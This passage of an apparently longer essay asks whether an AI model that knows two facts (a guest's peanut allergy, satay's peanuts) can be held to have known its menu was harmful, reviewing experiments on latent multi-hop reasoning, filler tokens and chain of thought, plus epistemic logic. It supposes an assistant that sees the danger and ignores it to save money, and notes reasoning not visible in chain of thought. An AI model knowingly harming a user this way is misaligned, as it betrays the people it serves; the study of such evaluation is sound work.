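But the 88.9% figure, which is 32 failures out of 36, is probably wrong. The failures reported for the five types of problem add up to only 28, or 78%. More seriously, the model is reported to have failed 11 of the 12 qualifying problems of one spatial type, but its overall accuracy on that type was 97%, or 32 out of 33, so it can have failed at most one. The reported failure rates for four of the five types would make more sense as success rates. If they are success rates, the model failed 9 of the 36 problems, or 25%.

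The way problems qualified is also suspect. Qwen solved 113 of the full problems but got all the component questions right for only 36, so it often solved a problem despite apparently failing to read one of the facts in it. The component questions may therefore have been a poor test of whether it had the facts. The test doesn't show that the model combined facts reliably, but it also isn't good evidence that facts in a prompt are especially hard to combine.

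*Physics of Language Models* has better evidence that small models can fail even when both facts are in the prompt. In its test, the prompt gives three people's birth years and says that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them. The model must then combine two of these statements to answer a question. A guess is right a third of the time. Most of the models, which had up to 8 billion parameters, did little better after training on at least a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of general text. The largest standard models got about half the questions right, but most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

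Those models had only been pretrained, while the Llama and Qwen models in the other two tests had also learned to follow instructions. That may be why Llama did better with its invented couples. But the models were small in both cases, and two facts are harder to combine in a long prompt full of other material than in two sentences side by side.

### When an honest miss is more likely

If the assistant wrote its menu without reasoning first, how easily it could have missed the danger depends on where it got the two facts. An honest miss is most plausible when it learned both from text that never used them together. Suppose a catering firm fine-tunes an assistant on its clients' records and, in separate documents, the recipes for its own sauces. The assistant might correctly say that Ruth can't eat peanuts and that the firm's "number four" sauce contains them, yet be unable to combine those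 facts without writing out its reasoning.

Satay is a less favourable case for the assistant. Ruth's allergy is new to it, but it is common knowledge that satay contains peanuts, and the assistant has probably read many warnings about them. In the closest experiment, the one with Nadia and Scala, a small model still missed most of the conclusions. An honest miss is therefore quite possible, but less likely than with the firm's own sauce. It is even less likely if the allergy and the recipe are next to each other in the prompt, and more likely if they are pages apart in a list of forty guests and their requirements.

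We can't infer from these comparisons how often a leading model would miss the danger. Zhang and colleagues used a network with eight layers, and the largest model that Karmim and colleagues trained had 774 million parameters. Both learned invented facts from far less varied text than a commercial model is trained on. Large models clearly don't all score near zero as these did, since the much bigger ones that Detkov and colleagues tested often combined two real facts without written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues add that trivia may be a poor guide to dangerous behaviour. The facts that matter for a harmful act may be in the prompt or especially prominent in the model's weights, which would make them easier to combine than trivia such as a stranger's birthplace.

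An evaluator usually can't inspect a commercial model's training text to see whether a fact ever appeared with others. Testing the assistant on similar problems with invented guests and dishes is more practical. The evaluator supplies each invented fact the same way the assistant got the real one, in the prompt or in fine-tuning text. For a fact from pretraining, such as the peanuts in satay, the evaluator can keep the real dish and invent only the guest.

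## How wording, extra tokens and written reasoning change what a model can conclude

If an evaluator tests the assistant on invented guests, the rate of missed dangers will depend on the test conditions as well as on the model. A model that nearly always misses a conclusion may nearly always draw it if the question names one item more directly, or if the model can reason in writing first. Even meaningless text before the answer can help. So whether the assistant could have worked out the danger to Ruth depends on the conditions it was working under.

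### The kind of fact in the middle

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure how often a model combines two facts to reach an answer. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model may correctly answer "the United States" only because her name and the country so often appear together.

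To prevent this, they removed every question whose subject and answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. They tested 41 models on the remaining 7,232 questions. They also discarded a question if the model could still answer it with the subject's name deleted, since it might have been guessing, or if it wrote down the bridge entity before answering. Without these precautions, the measured success rate was about three times as high. The subject and answer appeared together especially often for the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues had used to measure the compositionality gap, with 85% of the pairs found together in a single public training corpus.

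Yang and colleagues then looked at the questions for which a model recalled both single facts. When the bridge entity was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a certain university is located, GPT-4o answered 84.5% correctly. When the bridge entity was a year, as in a question about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born, it answered only 5.7% correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored similarly, at 82.6% and 6.7%.

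GPT-4o's overall score was 7.6%, but the intermediate answer was a year in 96% of the questions and a country in only 166 of them. If the proportions had been reversed, GPT-4o would have looked very good at combining facts. Yang and colleagues suspect that facts about countries more often appear together, or already combined, in training data. This fits the later finding that a network needs training in using a fact partway through a calculation.

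In the dinner example, the bridge entity is an ingredient, not a country or a year. Text about food often moves from a dish to an allergen to a warning, so peanuts may be more like countries than years in this respect, but an evaluator would have to test that.

### Newer models answering at once

Models from 2025 did much better on questions that use a number as an intermediate step. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt built a set of questions that each require finding a number, such as someone's age at death, and using it to identify something else. A two-hop question might ask for the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. A three-hop question might ask for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Pushkin's age at death. Always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

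Without written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones correctly. Anthropic's Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did much better than chance with four hops. These figures include questions for which a model may have lacked a fact, so they are not compositionality gaps. But missing facts explain very little of the failures of at least one model, Opus 4.5. It did worse than Opus 4 on the two-hop questions, yet it got 99.7% of the single steps right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

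The Gemini results are less certain than the others. Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt supplied the beginning of its answer and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. The model may still have reasoned without this showing in the response. Greenblatt estimated a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the scores, and noted that the unusual set-up could also have lowered them.

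Results for single questions were more extreme. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 each correctly added uranium's atomic number to the mathematician Euler's age at death in all 128 attempts. But Opus 4.5 failed all 128 attempts at a slightly harder question, which asks for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The addition is no harder, but the model must also get from the total to the element's name.

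On a wider set of questions like the harder one, Opus 4.5 got 7.3% right and Gemini 3 Pro got 36% right. Yet Gemini answered the Euler question correctly about 80% of the time, so a model's success rate on similar problems can differ greatly from its rate on the facts at issue. An evaluator who tests the assistant on invented guests and other dishes should also test it on peanuts and satay.

Opus 4.5 did much better when the prompt supplied the facts. Given a table of possible answers for each step, with the tables and the problem repeated, it answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than three quarters of the four-hop ones. It could do this by matching text from one table to the next, which is simpler than finding one guest's allergy in a long email. Still, it did far better than the small models that struggled to combine statements in their prompts.

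### GPT-6 Astra and the effect of a longer description

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, can combine many more facts without writing anything down. In one group of questions, it had to identify a city, then the inventor its airport is named after, then the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The city was always Belgrade, but the questions described it in different ways. The table compares Astra with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

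| How the question identified Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but calling the Danube the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but calling Ulm Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each model had 20 attempts at the questions in the first and last rows and 50 at the others. Both had instructions to give the final answer immediately, and OpenAI's system recorded no reasoning. Astra almost certainly knows that Einstein was born in Ulm, and it usually answered correctly when given Ulm, but it failed four times out of five when it had to supply Ulm itself.

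*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra scored 100% on a look-up task with up to ten hops, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. It also estimates that, without written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT), Astra can solve about half of the problems that take people somewhere between 15 and 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The Astra estimate is rough because the model had nearly perfect scores on many of the tests, and the researchers had to add hypothetical harder ones that they assumed it would fail. In an earlier forecast, based on data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra's looped architecture may help by giving the network more than one chance to retrieve a fact, though OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model.

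Failing to combine two facts was believable in GPT-5.5 but may therefore be much less believable in Astra. But Astra's abilities are uneven. Without written reasoning, it solved only 15% of KenKen number puzzles and 24% of crossword clues, so its general strength doesn't establish that it could have drawn a particular conclusion.

### Extra tokens that carry no information

Gemini 3 Pro's scores of 60% and 34% were achieved with filler tokens, which are meaningless text between a question and its answer, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300. Without them, Gemini answered 46% of two-hop questions and 18% of three-hop questions correctly. The same filler raised Opus 4's score from 17% to 31% with two hops, but only from 5% to 7% with three. Repeating the question also helped. When Opus 4.5 had to add two recalled numbers without worked examples, showing it the question five times raised its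 accuracy from 64.7% to 84.7%.

The ability to benefit from filler tokens seems fairly new. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler, while Opus 4.5 improved from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems.

Filler can help because a network processes every token in its input and can use its results for earlier tokens when it processes later ones. A row of dots gives it more positions at which to compute, even though the dots record no partial result and the network has no more layers than before. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked for this extra computation in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to give the last letter of an Indian state's capital. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on such questions from 61% to 70% and Kimi's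 from 69% to 75%.

To check whether the models were using the dots, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that required adding the same number to different facts, such as two people's ages at death. They copied DeepSeek's internal results for 100 dots from one question into the other. In 13% of cases, DeepSeek gave the answer to the question the results came from.

They also read off which number the network's internal state favoured at each layer. When DeepSeek had to add two recalled facts and got the answer wrong, both facts were still readable but the correct total was not. The missing total is weak evidence on its own, because the total normally appears just before the answer, and a model about to answer wrongly would be unlikely to show the correct one there. The presence of both facts is more informative, because it suggests that the model retrieved everything it needed but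 failed to combine it, as in the first explanation of the satay menu.

Filler doesn't always help, and when it does, it may not be because the model calculates more. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested a large Qwen model on three artificial tasks. Every type of filler helped it count variables, only some types helped it multiply, and none helped with multi-step arithmetic. Some types seemed to work partly by changing how the model responded in general. Even for Astra, filler raised accuracy on competition mathematics by up to 12 percentage points but lowered it by as much as 14 on a numerical test of strategic scheming.

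These results matter for the dinner because the assistant may list the starters before it reaches the satay. Writing that text may give it some of the same benefit as filler, though it also has to use those tokens to choose the starters. A test that requires a one-word answer about Ruth and satay could therefore underestimate what the assistant could work out while writing a full menu. The evaluator should ask for full menus with the same number of courses as the original.

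### What written reasoning recovers

Written reasoning helps far more than filler tokens. On the questions from Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o's score rose from 7.6% to 92.8% when it could write out its steps, and the difference between countries and years mostly disappeared. There were almost no questions that it could answer immediately but not with written reasoning.

Yu and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning would also correct failures on questions about four to eight historical events. When they let Qwen3-8B reason for up to about 16,000 tokens instead of four sentences, it correctly answered 70 to 75% of the questions it had previously failed despite knowing the facts. This estimate is based on 23 recoveries in 32 failures, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 55 to 84%. The comparison is with short reasoning, and the benefit over no reasoning might be larger.

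Some of these recoveries may have little to do with reasoning. A model sometimes fails a question under one prompt and gets it right under another simply because its answers are unstable. Yu and colleagues put 122 questions to Qwen2.5-7B in three prompt formats. The model knew the facts behind every question, but it gave the same answer in all three formats for only 24 of them. It declined to answer 46% of the questions, citing insufficient evidence, when the prompt was a plain question, but only 3% when the prompt asked for a few sentences of reasoning.

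The gains also varied by task. Long reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's failure rate on questions that asked it to rank four events from nearly 100% to 4%, but the model still failed 53% of questions that asked what came after a given event. Telling Qwen2.5-7B to think step by step cut its failure rate on four-fact questions from 70% to 39%, but the rate on two-fact questions stayed at about 12%. The standard prompt had already allowed some reasoning, which may have been enough for two facts.

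### Which conditions count for the knew-better test

The knew-better test counts even a latent ability to tell what the user wanted. By that standard, Opus 4.5 can answer the harder Euler question, because it would very likely get it right if it could reason in writing. If Opus 4.5 needed that answer to see that an act was harmful, but had to act without written reasoning, it would still count as able to see the harm, even though it failed the question in all 128 attempts under those conditions.

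The opposite standard would count only what the model can do with the exact original prompt and settings. If those settings remove all randomness, the model will produce the same menu every time. An assistant that ignored the danger to save money would then look as incapable as one that never noticed it.

A workable standard has to keep the conditions that affect inference and change those that might supply a motive. In the satay menu example, every dish would cost the same and nothing else would change. If the assistant then avoids the satay nearly every time, it could have drawn the conclusion under the original conditions. If it still often serves the satay, the evaluator can't assume it could have, even if it answers correctly when asked whether satay is safe for Ruth.

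An assistant that reasoned in writing before it chose the menu has less excuse for missing a two-fact conclusion. But in all the experiments with written reasoning, including the one where GPT-4o succeeded 92.8% of the time, the researchers asked for the conclusion directly. The host never asked whether any dish would harm a guest, so the assistant could have written two pages about the budget, the season and the wine without mentioning allergies.

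The high success rates apply to the dinner only if something raised the question of allergies. The host might have asked for a menu that was safe for everyone, or the assistant might have written "Ruth can't have peanuts" while going through the guest list. If it considered satay a few lines later, it only had to recall one well-known ingredient and compare it with what it had just written, so an honest miss would be surprising in a strong model. If its reasoning never touched on allergies, the evaluator knows only that it had the opportunity to work out the danger. The evaluator can't tell from its score on direct questions whether it was at fault for not using that opportunity.

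## Does knowing the premises imply knowing the conclusion?

According to Premise 3, anyone who knows a set of facts also knows what they entail. The experiments seem to refute this, since many models state two facts correctly but fail to draw the conclusion that follows from them. A defender could reply that these models can't have known both facts, because anyone who knows the premises already knows the conclusion. The standard definition of knowledge in formal logic supports this reply.

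Logical omniscience applies to two-hop questions because their answers follow logically from the two facts. In the experiment with invented people, the models learned that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. If both are true, Russ's spouse must have been born in Showing. A model that knows both facts but not this conclusion falls short of logical omniscience. Philosophers usually illustrate such failures with hard mathematics, such as someone who knows the axioms of arithmetic but not every theorem, and missing a two-hop conclusion is a much smaller failure of the same kind.

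### The standard definition

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave the definition in 1962, using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the definition is that an agent knows something if and only if it is true in every world compatible with what the agent knows. Suppose Zoe hears a hen clucking in a yard she can't see, and any dog there would be silent. Every world compatible with her information has a hen in the yard, so she knows there is a hen. Only some of them have a dog, so she doesn't know whether there is a dog.

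Logical omniscience follows in four lines:

1. If an agent knows p, then p is true in every world compatible with what the agent knows.
2. If p entails q, then q is true in every world where p is true.
3. So q is true in every world compatible with what the agent knows.
4. By the definition, the agent knows q.

The same reasoning works for several premises. If each is true in all the compatible worlds, then they are all true together in those worlds, and so is anything they jointly entail.

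Suppose a model knows that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. If it didn't know where Russ's spouse was born, there would have to be a world compatible with what it knows in which Russ's spouse was born somewhere else. No such world is possible, because both facts hold in every world compatible with what the model knows. Under Hintikka's definition, then, a model with a composition gap can't exist. Whatever the test results, we would have to conclude that the model either knew the answer or lacked one of the facts.

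Hintikka did not think that real people know everything that follows from what they know. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, quotes him as saying that a person who follows the consequences of a known fact far enough will come to know them, but that "Nothing is said about whether anybody will actually do so." Hintikka's point was that someone who knows p can't defend a claim not to know q after seeing an argument that q follows from p. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, objects that once we remove the flaws from this defence, all that remains is that q is provable from p. Even if the defence worked, it would apply only to an agent that had seen the argument. The assistant would probably accept at once that satay is dangerous for Ruth if the host explained why, but the host had not done so when the assistant wrote the menu.

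The philosopher Robert Stalnaker considers two ways to read the definition as an idealization. It may describe ideal agents, who reason perfectly and without effort. Premise 3 is then true of them, but not of an assistant that sometimes fails to draw conclusions that require combining two facts. Or it may describe ordinary agents in an "implicit" sense of knowing, in which an agent knows whatever follows from its information. Premise 3 is then true of the assistant too, and so is step 4, that it knew the menu was harmful.

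However, implicit knowledge is very easy to have. In this sense, anyone who looks at a scrambled Rubik's cube and understands how it turns already knows how to solve it. An assistant that never connected Ruth with the sauce would implicitly know of the danger, as would one that saw the danger and ignored it. Premise 5, which treats acting on such knowledge as a failure of intent, is plausible only if the assistant had recognized the harm. The argument would therefore have to use "know" in the implicit sense in step 4 and in the ordinary sense in premise 5.

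### Four ways to describe an agent that misses conclusions

Logicians have also revised the definition to allow for agents with ordinary limits. Halpern and Pucella compare four of these revised definitions in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. The table applies each to a model that knows the two facts about Russ and Hay but not the conclusion.

| Repair | The agent knows a statement if | How it describes the model's failure |
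|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | it is on a list of the statements the agent knows | The list contains the two facts but not the conclusion |
| Awareness | it is true in every world the agent considers possible, and the agent is aware of it | The conclusion is true in all those worlds, but the model is not aware of it |
| Algorithmic knowledge | the agent's procedure for checking statements returns "yes" | When the procedure checks the conclusion, it does not return "yes" |
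| Impossible worlds | it is true in every world the agent considers possible, some of which may break the laws of logic | In one of those worlds, both facts are true but Russ's spouse was born elsewhere |

All four approaches can describe a composition gap, so an agent can coherently know two facts and miss their conclusion. But they can describe almost anything else too. Halpern and Pucella restate an older theorem that, for any finite list of statements, each approach can represent an agent that knows exactly those statements. (Two of the approaches can do this only if they allow an agent that rules out every genuinely possible world.) They can therefore also represent a model that knows where Russ's spouse was born but knows neither of the two facts that imply it. To choose between the approaches, Halpern and Pucella ask what causes an agent's failure.

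The syntactic repair explains nothing, because an evaluator would have to test whether the model knows each statement before listing it, and the list would only record the results. The list could also include the statement that Jones is horrendously late but omit the statement that Jones is late. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) point out in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* that nobody can know the first without knowing the second.

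Unawareness best explains a missing belief when the agent lacks a concept. An eighteenth-century king could believe that he would avoid war with France without having any belief about nuclear war. The models in the Russ experiment had all the concepts they needed, since they could correctly answer questions about marriages and birthplaces. We could still stipulate that a model was unaware of the combined statement, but this would give us another unexplained list.

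There is a further problem when the agent has degrees of confidence. The conclusion about Russ is true in every world where both facts are true, so the awareness approach gives it a probability of 1, whether or not the model is aware of it. But the open models in the Russ experiment didn't favour the right city at all. The impossible-worlds approach can represent this by spreading the probability over worlds in which Russ's spouse was born in different cities. (The probability that a model will write a word is only a rough guide to its degree of belief.)

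It is difficult to decide which impossible worlds to include. Hintikka adopted this approach in 1975, but admitted only worlds whose contradictions were too subtle for a competent logician to notice. He compared checking a statement to drawing individuals from an urn. In his impossible worlds, the set of individuals available can change after the first draw. But drawing one individual, Hay, is enough to confirm that someone married to Russ was born in Showing, so this is true in every one of Hintikka's worlds where both facts are true. His version therefore can't describe the two-hop miss.

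Halpern and Pucella suggest starting with every world that fits a rough description and removing those that fail a simple test. An agent with more time can apply a stricter test and remove more of the impossible worlds. A language model might apply only a weak test in a single forward pass, but a test strict enough to remove the worlds in which Russ's spouse was born outside Showing when it reasons in writing. We would still need experiments to find out which contradictions each test detects.

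Algorithmic knowledge fits more naturally, because a language model is a procedure we can run. Halpern and Pucella apply this approach to an eavesdropper who intercepts an encrypted message. The eavesdropper knows what the message says only if the available keys are enough to extract it, even though the intercepted text and the missing key together determine the content. By the same standard, the models in the Russ experiment knew the conclusion when they ran with written reasoning but not when they had to answer immediately. What a model knows then depends partly on the elicitation condition, and evaluators already have to treat it that way.

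But the procedure only checks the statements it receives. If the host asked whether satay was dangerous for Ruth, the assistant would probably say yes, so it would count as knowing this even while writing the menu, when nobody had asked. Algorithmic knowledge therefore describes a two-hop test, where the question is explicit, better than the dinner.

### Three principles called closure

A defender of premise 3 doesn't need full logical omniscience. The danger to Ruth takes only a few simple steps, so a more modest principle of closure might be enough. At least three principles go by that name:

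- Closure under entailment: whoever knows p knows everything that p entails.
- Closure under known entailment: whoever knows p, and knows that p entails q, knows q.
- Closure under competent deduction: whoever competently deduces q from p, and knows p throughout, knows q.

Real agents' knowledge is not closed under entailment. In an example from Hawke and colleagues, someone knows that 113 guests attended a ball. This entails that the number of guests was prime, but the person may not know it is prime.

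Closure under known entailment is harder to dismiss. A capable model would almost certainly agree that if Russ's spouse is Hay and Hay was born in Showing, then Russ's spouse was born in Showing. If it knows this and both facts, the principle implies that it knows where Russ's spouse was born. But the model still has to combine the entailment with the two facts, and it may fail to do so. Asking about the entailment doesn't test whether the model can do this, because the question already puts the two facts together.

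People can fail in the same way. *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak 1983) describes a man called Jones who has proved that a = b at one stage of a long derivation and that b = c at another. Jones would assent to either if asked, and presumably knows that two things equal to a third are equal to each other. Yet he may wonder whether a = c and be unable to find out. Cherniak points out that we aren't tempted to say that Jones didn't believe that a = b.

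Philosophers who debate closure usually mean closure under competent deduction, whose best-known defenders are Timothy Williamson and John Hawthorne. The principle requires the agent to know the premises throughout, because a deduction can destroy knowledge as well as extend it. Hawke and colleagues describe Beth, who knows that a theorem is true because a trusted tutor told her. A trusted professor has also told her, wrongly, that a second theorem is true. When Beth works out that the two are inconsistent, she reasonably stops believing the first and so no longer knows it.

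Closure under competent deduction is plausible, but it doesn't apply to an agent that never made the deduction. It applies to the models when they wrote out the step from Russ to Hay and then to Showing, but not when they answered immediately. Settling the remaining philosophical disputes about closure wouldn't help the host either. Philosophers disagree, for example, about whether someone who sees a zebra and deduces that it isn't a cleverly disguised mule thereby knows that it isn't, but both sides assume that the person made the deduction.

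To use this principle against the assistant, the host would first have to show that the assistant deduced the danger from what it knew about Ruth and satay. But premise 3 was supposed to let the host infer that the assistant knew of the danger from its knowledge of the two facts, without evidence of that deduction. If the host had such evidence, premise 3 would add very little.

### Could a model know the facts and miss something obvious?

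A better defense of premise 3 starts from what it takes to have a belief. In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak imagines someone who supposedly believes that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains. This person is below the dam and doesn't want to drown, but never concludes that the dam will break and so never has a reason to run. Cherniak argues that an agent that drew no useful conclusions from its supposed beliefs wouldn't have those beliefs, because we couldn't predict anything it would do by attributing them to it.

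Cherniak's condition for having beliefs is that an agent must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful given its beliefs and desires. If it had to make all of them, no human would have beliefs, because anyone with beliefs would have to find most of mathematics trivial.

The condition is about belief, but it extends to knowledge if knowing something requires believing it. Suppose an assistant can recite that satay contains peanuts but never uses this when it writes a shopping list, plans a meal or answers a question about allergies. It would be odd to insist that it knows this. A defender could then argue that an assistant that knows both facts must at least draw the obvious conclusions from them. The danger to Ruth is obvious, so premise 3 would be true in this case.

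But this reply makes premise 1 much harder to establish. If knowing both facts guarantees drawing the conclusion, an assistant that didn't draw the conclusion didn't know both facts. The satay menu could have come from an assistant that saw the danger and disregarded it, or from one that missed the danger and so, on this view, didn't know both facts. The assistant's correct answers about Ruth's allergy and the ingredients of satay can't show which happened, even if it gives them however the questions are phrased, because being able to state a fact is no longer enough for knowing it. The host would have to show that the assistant could use the two facts together, which is the ability in dispute.

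The same applies to the experiments, where the models that learned about Russ and Hay recalled the individual facts almost perfectly but, on this strict view, didn't know them. The composition gap would disappear because every failure to combine facts would count as a failure to know them. This would protect premise 3, but it would give us no more reason than before to blame the models.

Cherniak's view is less strict. An agent can miss one inference, even an obvious one, and still hold the belief, provided the agent uses it often enough elsewhere. Cherniak's example is Smith, who holds a lit match near the opening of a gasoline tank to see whether the tank is empty. Smith believes that flames ignite gasoline, since he lights bonfires with matches, and he believes that the match has a flame, since he wouldn't touch its tip. He doesn't want to die. According to Cherniak, Smith misses the danger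 because people can only combine beliefs that they are thinking about at the same time, and Smith was thinking of the match as a source of light.

It makes more sense to say that Smith believed all along that the match could start a fire, and failed to use that belief once, than to say he didn't really believe it at that moment. Cherniak argues that the second description would mean people change their minds every time they act on a belief, forget it, and act on it again. If the assistant uses both facts about the dinner in other tasks, we can say the same of it as of Smith. Premise 1 is then safe, but premise 3 fails, because the assistant knew both facts and may still have missed the danger.

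A defender might therefore limit premise 3 to facts that the agent has in mind together. Cherniak applies a stricter standard to such facts. If Jones were thinking about both a = b and b = c and still denied seeing that a = c, we would suspect that the denial was insincere or that Jones hadn't really brought both to mind.

It is harder to say when a language model has two facts in mind. If it has just written both in its chain of thought, the stricter standard seems fair, and a strong model would rarely miss a simple conclusion. But facts can be present inside the network without leading to the conclusion, as when DeepSeek V3 seemed to retrieve two numbers but failed to add them. Adding two numbers differs from noticing an allergen, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will combine facts that are present together. Cherniak bases the stricter standard on how human memory works,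 and notes that it is easy to imagine believers with a different kind of memory.

Hoek's *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* makes Cherniak's idea more precise. It treats each belief as an answer to a question. A rational agent must believe the direct consequences of its beliefs, which are the parts of those answers, but need not believe the other consequences. Someone who believes that it is 13 March must also believe that it is March, because the month is part of the date. The question of where Russ's spouse was born is not part of the question of who Russ married or of where Hay was born. On Hoek's theory, a model can therefore believe both facts without believing the conclusion and still be minimally rational.

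In Hoek's example, Joe knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that the party is on Wednesday, but he hasn't connected the two facts. When he checks his diary and finds nothing for Wednesday evening, he concludes that he is free. Hoek counts Joe's beliefs as inconsistent, but not blatantly so.

Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal argue that theories of this kind avoid some problems of logical omniscience but face closely related ones. Even if Hoek is right, only a very limited version of premise 3 holds. An assistant that knows Ruth is allergic to peanuts and shellfish knows that she is allergic to peanuts. If the guest list stated that satay would make Ruth ill, an assistant that knew this would know of the danger without combining any facts. The original assistant had to infer the danger from separate facts about her allergy and the sauce.

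That leaves a version of premise 3 restricted to conclusions that are obvious to the agent. Cherniak holds that what we can expect an agent to infer depends on which inferences are easy for that kind of agent. We know fairly well which inferences are easy for people, but we can't assume that the same ones are easy for a language model. People find it about equally obvious how to combine two facts whether they are linked by a country or by a year. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o usually succeeded with countries but nearly always failed with years. A defender who relies on obviousness therefore has to measure how often the model draws conclusions like the one at issue, under the conditions in which it acted.

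## Knowledge as information an agent can reach

The assistant could know about Ruth's allergy and about satay without knowing that its menu was dangerous, so step 4 of the argument needs other support. An evaluator could ask what information the assistant could use when it wrote the menu. Accessible knowledge is stored information that an agent can use in its current task. Philosophers developed this idea to explain how people can have information and still miss what follows from it.

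### Stalnaker's question-and-answer machine

In a 1991 paper on logical omniscience, Robert Stalnaker considered a simple machine that answers questions by looking up stored sentences or computing answers from them. Counting only the stored sentences as its knowledge would leave out answers it could compute in an instant, while counting everything they imply would include answers it could not reach in a century. A natural compromise is that the machine knows whatever it can produce quickly enough when someone asks.

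Stalnaker found three difficulties with this compromise. The first is that access comes in degrees, so any limit on the computing allowed will be somewhat arbitrary. On the two-hop questions from Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o would count as knowing very few of the answers if the limit were a single forward pass, and nearly all of them if it were a page of reasoning.

Access also depends on the question. Finding the prime factors of 1591 by trial division means trying twelve primes, from 2 to 37. Confirming that the factors are 37 and 43 takes one multiplication and a check that both are prime. The correct answers carry the same information, but a person with limited time might manage only the confirmation. It is then unclear whether that person knew the factors before being asked. The dinner raises the same problem, because the host never asked whether satay was safe for Ruth.

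Finally, information may be available for one kind of action and not for another. A shrewd but inarticulate chess player uses information about the position to choose good moves, but can't produce it in answer to a question. Similarly, a cyclist usually begins a right turn by steering slightly left, yet most cyclists will say the opposite if asked to explain how to turn. An evaluator who relied on their answers would be wrong about what information guides their riding.

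### Access tables

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) respond to these difficulties by replacing a single list of what an agent knows with an access table. Each row pairs an elicitation condition, such as a question or a task, with the information the agent can use immediately in that condition.

In one example, Jack has a neighbor called Beatrice Ogden in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. If we say that Jack believes Beatrice lives there, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions. If we say that he doesn't believe it, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither. A table with one row for each question correctly predicts both responses.

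The theory behind these tables, called fragmentation, goes back to Stalnaker and David Lewis. They held that a person's beliefs can be divided into several bodies of information, each coherent in itself and guiding behavior in different situations. Elga and Rayo intend the table to describe what information an agent can use and when, whatever the mechanism, so the rows needn't correspond to separate parts of a brain or a network.

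Elga and Rayo recommend using enough rows to capture how the agent behaves but few enough to show a pattern. If every prompt had its own row, the table would only list what the agent did and would predict nothing. If the rows were too broad, Jack's two questions would share a row, and the table would miss the difference between them.

### A table for Russ

The experiment with invented people is a simple example. Balesni and colleagues asked their models four kinds of question about chains such as Russ, Hay and Showing. The table shows the results for chains whose two-hop questions were not in the training text.

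| Elicitation condition | Typical result | Information accessible |
|---|---|---|
| "Who is Russ married to?" | Correct | Russ's spouse is Hay |
| "In which city was Hay born?" | Correct | Hay was born in Showing |
| "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with an instruction to answer directly | No better than chance | Nothing that favors Showing over other cities |
| The same question, with an instruction to answer step by step | Usually correct | Russ's spouse is Hay, Hay was born in Showing, and so Russ's spouse was born in Showing |

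The model knew who Russ's spouse was when asked about his marriage, and where Hay was born when asked about Hay. Neither result shows that it could have used both facts together. It knew where Russ's spouse was born when it could write out the steps, but not when it had to answer the two-hop question directly.

In the step-by-step row, the model's written reasoning changes the elicitation condition as it writes. Once the model has written "Hay", it is in much the same position as if someone had asked it about Hay, and different information can become available to it.

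Without qualification, the model knew where Russ's spouse was born if access in one row is enough for knowledge, but not if knowledge requires access in every row. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo reject both standards for ordinary belief. They imagine someone who can spell "dreamt" but can't think of an English word that ends in "MT". While this person is stuck, the row for the puzzle gives a low probability to "dreamt" being such a word. If a high probability in any one row were enough for belief, the puzzler would believe both that "dreamt" is an English word ending in "MT" and that it isn't. If belief required a high probability in every row, the puzzler would not believe that "dreamt" is spelled that way, despite being able to spell it.

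Their alternative is to attribute a belief when the whole table predicts enough of the behavior that usually goes with that belief. By this standard, the model clearly believed that Russ was married to Hay, but whether it believed the conclusion about Showing is borderline. The table itself gives more information than a yes-or-no answer about what the model believed.

One row can also contradict another. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Zhiyun Shi (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on changed facts about real subjects, such as a person's country of citizenship. The models could state the new fact 97 to 100% of the time. But when a question used the new fact as its first hop, such as who is the head of state of that person's country, they were right only about 30% of the time. Before the change, they answered 51 to 55% of the same questions correctly from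 the original facts.

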